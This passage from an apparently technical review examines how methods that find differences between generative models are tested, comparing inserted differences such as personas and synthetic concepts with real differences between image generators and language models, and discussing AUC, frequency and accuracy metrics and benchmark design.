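| Name the inserted persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Do not name it | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Pope and colleagues explain that the hypotheses in the second row usually describe related but less specific traits. Hypotheses that name the persona predict better on average, but the standard deviations in the same context are 0.03 and 0.06, so the two groups overlap, and a hypothesis with an AUC of 0.93 could easily belong to either.

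A description can help a judge predict which generator made an image even if part of the description is false. Suppose a method reports that generator A adds flames and draws more cats, but only the claim about flames is true. A judge could identify A's images by the flames alone, so the description would score well despite the false claim about cats. Testing each claim separately would reveal the error.

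A correct description can also score badly if the test prompts rarely bring out the difference. In the flames example, only 3% of A's images over all 1,000 prompts contain flames. A judge given the exact known answer, who recognised all of these images and guessed on the rest, would reach an AUC of 0.03 + 0.97/2 ≈ 0.52. On prompts that mention strong emotion, the same answer would reach 0.80. The vague report about red palettes got 0.65 on its own prompts, so a poor choice of test prompts could make it score higher than the correct answer.

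Kempf and colleagues measure prediction by frequency and accuracy instead. For each of n new prompts, their judge sees both models' answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis is about. The verdict J is 1 if the judge attributes the behaviour to the expected model, −1 if it attributes it to the other, and 0 if it chooses neither.

frequency = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

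accuracy = (number with J = 1) / (number with J ≠ 0)

Suppose the judge checks the red-palette report on 100 new prompts about dramatic scenes and finds A's image redder on 35, B's redder on 5 and no clear difference on 60. Frequency is 40% and accuracy is 35/40, or 87.5%. The report gets these fairly good scores without any mention of flames.

Frequency measures how often the judge finds that two models' answers differ in a behaviour, not how often the behaviour occurs. The judge chooses neither answer when both show the behaviour equally, so two models that put a table in every answer would get a frequency of zero for tables. For the two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the judge's frequency for greater use of tables was 11.4%. This is close to the gap of about 13 percentage points found by a direct search, which counted tables in 0.7% of the older release's answers and 13.9% of the newer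 one's.

Neither figure measures what a method missed or whether a description is useful. The hypotheses "uses tables" and "uses more pipe and hyphen characters" had almost the same accuracy, 96.5% and 95.7%. Kempf and colleagues therefore had three other language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. On a five-point scale of abstraction, "uses tables" scored 3.0 and "uses more pipe and hyphen characters" scored 1.33.

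Accuracy also depends on the pair. Kempf and colleagues' two methods both averaged above 87% on the two organisms, but on the Gemini releases the language-model method averaged 63% and the sparse-autoencoder method 72%. The differences between the releases were probably subtler. Accuracy is therefore only comparable between methods tested on the same pair.

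## What a pass shows about two real generators

People test difference-finding methods on inserted differences in order to use them on real ones. The argument from one to the other goes like this:

1. The method recovers the differences that testers insert.
2. Inserted differences resemble real ones in size, frequency and kind.
3. In other respects, the two sides of the test pair are about as alike as two real generators.
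4. So the method will find the differences between two real generators.

A controlled test measures only the first step, recovery. The second and third steps need separate evidence, and most of the available evidence is against them.

### Size, frequency and kind

Pope and colleagues ran the same procedure on inserted personas and on three pairs whose differences nobody had written down beforehand. One pair included the Llama model with ten edited facts, another included the Llama model with Harry Potter unlearned, and the third compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The table gives the average AUC of the validated hypotheses, where 0.5 is chance, and the share of hypotheses that passed.

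| Difference | Persona statements | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted persona | 0.94 (99%) | not run | not run |
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.74 (80%) | 0.70 (51%) | 0.71 (84%) |
| Ten edited facts | 0.63 (30%) | 0.71 (75%) | 0.71 (84%) |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | none passed | 0.59 (20%) | 0.58 (4%) |

The inserted differences are much stronger, although part of the 0.94 AUC comes from the survey instruction that accompanied every persona. The number of answers needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of the AUC's distance from 0.5, so detecting an AUC of 0.59 as reliably as one of 0.94 takes about 24 times as many answers. With the 80 answers per hypothesis used in the persona tests, a typical unlearning difference would have fallen short of the AUC of about 0.61 needed to pass.

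Real differences also tend to appear less consistently than those introduced for a test. A check of ID² confirmed that the attribute showed up in most of the altered images. When CompCon searched for the prompts that lead to wet streets in PixArt's images, its final description led to the difference on only 52% of new prompts.

For some methods more than others, the inserted differences resemble those found between real generators. In PromptSplit's controlled tests, Lotfian and colleagues changed colours, painting styles, film genres and historical events. When they compared SDXL with PixArt-Σ on captions of ordinary photographs, the main modes of difference included the geometry of tennis courts and the placement of plates, which resemble nothing in the controlled tests. These differences are also hard to describe in a phrase, whereas an inserted difference always has a short description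 because someone had to write it down first.

ID²'s attributes are closer to what CompCon reported for real generators, such as flames and wet streets. But ID² excludes by design the cases where one generator omits something the prompt calls for, because its original prompts never mention the attribute. In one such case, Dunlap and colleagues found that PixArt draws decay when a prompt describes an abandoned place, while SDXL-Lightning often fails to.

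Model organisms can also be too easy a test because narrow training leaves traces of its topic even when the model processes unrelated text, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* showed.

### The other differences in a real pair

When one generator produces both sides of a pair, its traits other than the known difference appear on both sides and cancel out. Two real generators differ on every prompt, often in ways that a classifier can detect but people can't see.

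The eigenvalue formula derived earlier shows what this could do to PromptSplit. Suppose that SDXL had made one side of the style test and PixArt-Σ the other, and that their usual lighting and texture lowered the similarity between their mountain photographs to 0.9. The mountains are a third of the data, so they would have an eigenvalue of

1/3 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.145

even though nobody changed the style of the mountains. A difference that replaced every image on a tenth of the prompts could reach only 0.1 and would rank lower. The mountain mode wouldn't be a false alarm, because the lighting and texture really do differ. But a user could easily end up with a list of the most common subjects, each of which shows the same house style. PromptSplit's success in ignoring SDXL's mountains when SDXL drew both sets gives no indication of how it would cope.

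Methods that write descriptions have a similar problem, since they can miss a difference that appears on a few prompts when there is also a difference in overall colour or answer length. A test with one generator on both sides resembles a comparison of two releases of the same product more than a comparison of products from two companies. But even two releases can be hard to compare. Kempf and colleagues' methods were much less accurate on two versions of Gemini than on model organisms.

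### Embeddings, prompts and settings

PromptSplit's results on digits and paintings show that DINOv2 gives different embeddings to grey and coloured digits, and to paintings and photographs. They don't show whether DINOv2 separates a normal hand from one with six fingers. A user who cares about hands would need a test pair of generators known to differ in how they draw hands.

The choice of prompts can even affect which of two models seems to have changed more. In Pope and colleagues' table, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced far more validated differences than the factual edits when the prompts were persona statements (80% against 30%), but fewer when they came from BOLD (51% against 75%). Testers who insert a difference can pick prompts that bring it out, but someone comparing two real generators can't, because they don't yet know what the difference is.

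Researchers may also run a method differently on real generators than on a benchmark. On ID², CompCon used the same thresholds for every item. For the real generators, Dunlap and colleagues looked through the prompts that CompCon had marked as diverging and set the thresholds by hand, separately for each reported difference. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure the procedure that produced the real findings, because that procedure included a person's judgment. That person may have improved the results or favoured differences that looked interesting.

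### Making the tests harder

Testers can answer some of these objections by weakening the inserted difference. Dunlap and colleagues did this in the VisDiff paper by swapping images between the two sets. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a difference can be weak.

AD-Diff Bench has 320 pairs of image sets of cars, pedestrians and other things found on roads. Both sets in a pair show the same category of object but differ in a property. Lowering the "purity" swaps images between the sets, so that the property is more common in one set but still present in the other, as when pedestrians wear hats more often in one city than in another. Lowering the "concentration" makes the property rare in one set and leaves it nearly absent from the other, as when a few drivers start to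 buy pink cars.

These two kinds of weakness cause different problems for a method. Take a gap of 3 percentage points, with 1,000 images on each side:

| | Low purity | Low concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the property | 515 against 485 | 30 against 0 |
| How often chance alone gives a gap this large | nearly 20% of the time | about once in 500 million tries |
| Expected number in a sample of 20 from each side | about 10 against 10 | 0.6 against 0 |

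A method may never propose a rare property, even if it can easily confirm the property once someone has proposed it. VisDiff reads captions of 20 images per set in each of three rounds. If 3% of the images in one set contain flames, a round has only a 12% chance of including two or more of them, and the chance that at least one of the three rounds does so is 32%. Low concentration is usually the better model for two generators, because a habit tied to certain prompts is rare overall and may be absent from the other generator.

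AD-Diff Bench also includes some natural variation. In 80 of its pairs, the first set contains the 100 images that best match a keyword, and the second is a random sample from the same category. However, the benchmark uses CLIP to select the matching images, which favours any method that also uses CLIP to rank its descriptions.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two models together. They inserted many differences at once between the two sides of an artificial dataset. The data contained 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in activation space. About 51 concepts existed only on one side, another 51 only on the other, and both sides shared the rest. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To imitate a second architecture,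 they put one side's concepts through a random affine transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift them, so that the two sides represented the same concepts differently.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a standard crosscoder with a new version that reserves some features for each model. The new version recovered more of the 102 unshared concepts, especially when it had fewer features than there were concepts to learn. It usually also gave more false alarms. Some were shared concepts that it assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than having an extra one to check. A test with one inserted difference would have shown little of this trade-off.

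An affine transformation is still only a mild imitation of a second architecture, because a crosscoder has separate weights for each side and can in principle undo the transformation exactly. Two real models may not be related so simply.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a pair whose differences were not known. To check whether a feature belonged to only one model, they trained a separate linear map to translate it into the other. They then used the feature to steer both models' answers, and an LLM judge rated how similar the effects were. More of the new version's features than the standard crosscoder's had different effects in the two models. This suggests that those features belonged to one model, although a poor translation would give the same result. The new version also found several pro-China features in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in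 Llama, while the standard crosscoder found only one broad pro-China feature. In this case, the version that recovered more inserted differences also seemed to do better on a real pair.

Methods' rankings on controlled tests don't always hold on real generators. In their controlled tests, Jiang and colleagues found no clear advantage for sparse-autoencoder features over asking GPT-5 for the main difference. On real chat models, the properties their method reported differed more in frequency than those reported by two language-model baselines. For example, it found that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models do. The two tests used different baselines and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone choosing a method by the controlled scores alone could well have chosen to ask a language model instead.

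### Inserting a difference into a real pair

Testers could also add a known difference to one of two real generators. For instance, they could ask PixArt for neon colours on 50 peaceful prompts and compare its images with SDXL-Lightning's. A method would have to find the neon among all the natural differences between the two. None of the benchmarks above works this way, but Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they tested a search for odd correlations within a single collection of texts. They hid ten artificial texts, some combining Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the inserted correlations, while a language model found or missed them depending on the order of the texts.

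A test like this can't directly identify false alarms, because an unexpected report may describe a real difference that nobody listed. But it could give a rough estimate of how many differences a method misses. Suppose testers insert 20 differences, and the method finds 12 of them (60%) along with 30 natural differences, which the testers didn't insert, that hold up on new prompts. If natural differences are as easy to find as inserted ones, those 30 are 60% of a total of about 50, and the method missed about 20. If natural differences are only half as easy to find, the total is about 100 and the method missed about 70. The estimate therefore depends on how closely the inserted differences resemble natural ones, so testers would do best to insert some that are as weak and rare as those found in earlier comparisons of real generators.

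### Real pairs with a partly measured answer

For some real pairs, researchers can measure some of the differences directly, without inserting any. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of the next one. With both of their methods, they found that the preview used more tables, a change Google hadn't documented. The direct count mentioned earlier confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers containing equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

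The language-model method partly missed the extra mathematical notation. It said only that the stable version lacked advanced formatting, while the sparse-autoencoder method reported the notation directly. Once researchers have confirmed one method's finding by counting, they can use it as a known answer to test another method. This doesn't help with differences that both methods missed, and it favours differences that a text search can find. For example, both methods reported that the stable version had a more conversational, narrative style, but no simple count can settle whether they were right.

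The VibeCheck paper includes a similar count. VibeCheck reported that Llama 3 70B uses more personal pronouns than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Dunlap and colleagues found that "I", "we" and "you" appeared about three times as often in Llama's answers.

When each answer is only a name, counting the names can show nearly all of the difference between two generators. In Lotfian and colleagues' test with celebrities, cities and cars, Gemma 3 mostly repeated one or two names per group, while Llama 3.2 varied its answers. PromptSplit's top three modes agreed with these counts.

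For these prompts, the counts give a nearly complete list of differences, which is rare for two real generators. The models differed in all three groups, which made the test easier because PromptSplit had no group to ignore. Lotfian and colleagues also compared the modes with the counts only by eye. They could have listed the names with the largest gaps and checked how many PromptSplit ranked near the top.

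The counts also show how often a model repeats the same answer, which PromptSplit's leading modes can obscure. Suppose Gemma always names the same car, and Llama divides its answers equally among ten cars, including that one. If the embedding treats the cars as unrelated, Gemma's car gives one eigenvalue of −0.3, and each of the other nine gives one of about +0.033. A user who looks only at the positive eigenvalues, which are the ones shown for this test, would see nine small differences instead of one large one. In practice, Sentence-BERT probably gives car names similar embeddings, which would merge many of the nine into one mode. Even then, the user couldn't learn from a list of Llama's cars that Gemma nearly always gives the same answer.

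People can list differences that no program could count. Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck against annotators' list of ten differences between answers from GPT-3.5 and from people. VibeCheck's top ten findings matched eight of them, and three of its findings matched the same one, that GPT-3.5 gives longer and more detailed answers. It missed the other two, which were the point about invented facts and the observation that GPT-3.5 sticks to the question while people change the subject.

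Eight out of ten is a generous count because two of the matches are loose. Dunlap and colleagues matched VibeCheck's "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the annotators' "refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge". They also matched VibeCheck's point about advising users to see a professional with the annotators' point that GPT-3.5 shows less bias and harmful information. Counting each of these as half a match gives an overlap of seven out of ten, and leaving them out gives six.

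Dunlap and colleagues attribute the misses to GPT-4o, which proposed the differences and may share GPT-3.5's weaknesses. A model that can't detect invented facts won't report that another model invents them. Controlled tests that insert a tone or a film genre would not expose this weakness.

All these comparisons are more realistic than tests with inserted differences, because nobody chose the differences to suit a test and the method had to find them among everything else that differed. But unless the answers are short enough to count in full, the measured differences are only those that someone thought to count or happened to notice.

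### What a failed test shows

Because most controlled tests are easier than real comparisons, users usually learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose half of all methods are good, meaning they can find weak differences between real generators. An easy test might be passed by 95% of the good methods and 70% of the rest. A pass then raises the chance that a method is good from 50% to only 58%, while a failure lowers it to 14%. If 60% of the good methods and 20% of the rest pass a harder test, a pass raises the chance to 75% and a failure lowers it to 33%.

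This reasoning assumes that there was a difference to find. There hardly was one when Kempf and colleagues' methods failed to report that a model assumed its user was a woman.

A method may also fail because of a part that can be replaced. For example, VisDiff scored almost zero on chest X-rays but did much better once Shen and colleagues gave it models trained on X-rays.
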